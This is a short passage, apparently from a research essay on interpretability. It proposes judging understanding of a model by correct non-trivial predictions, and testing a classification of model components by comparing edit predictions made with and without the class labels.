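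They accept a correct, non-trivial prediction as evidence of understanding, provided the subject matters for safety. This standard also suggests a way to test a classification of components. A researcher could label components in a current model by class, predict what will happen when someone edits them, and compare the predictions with those of a colleague who has the same data but no labels.
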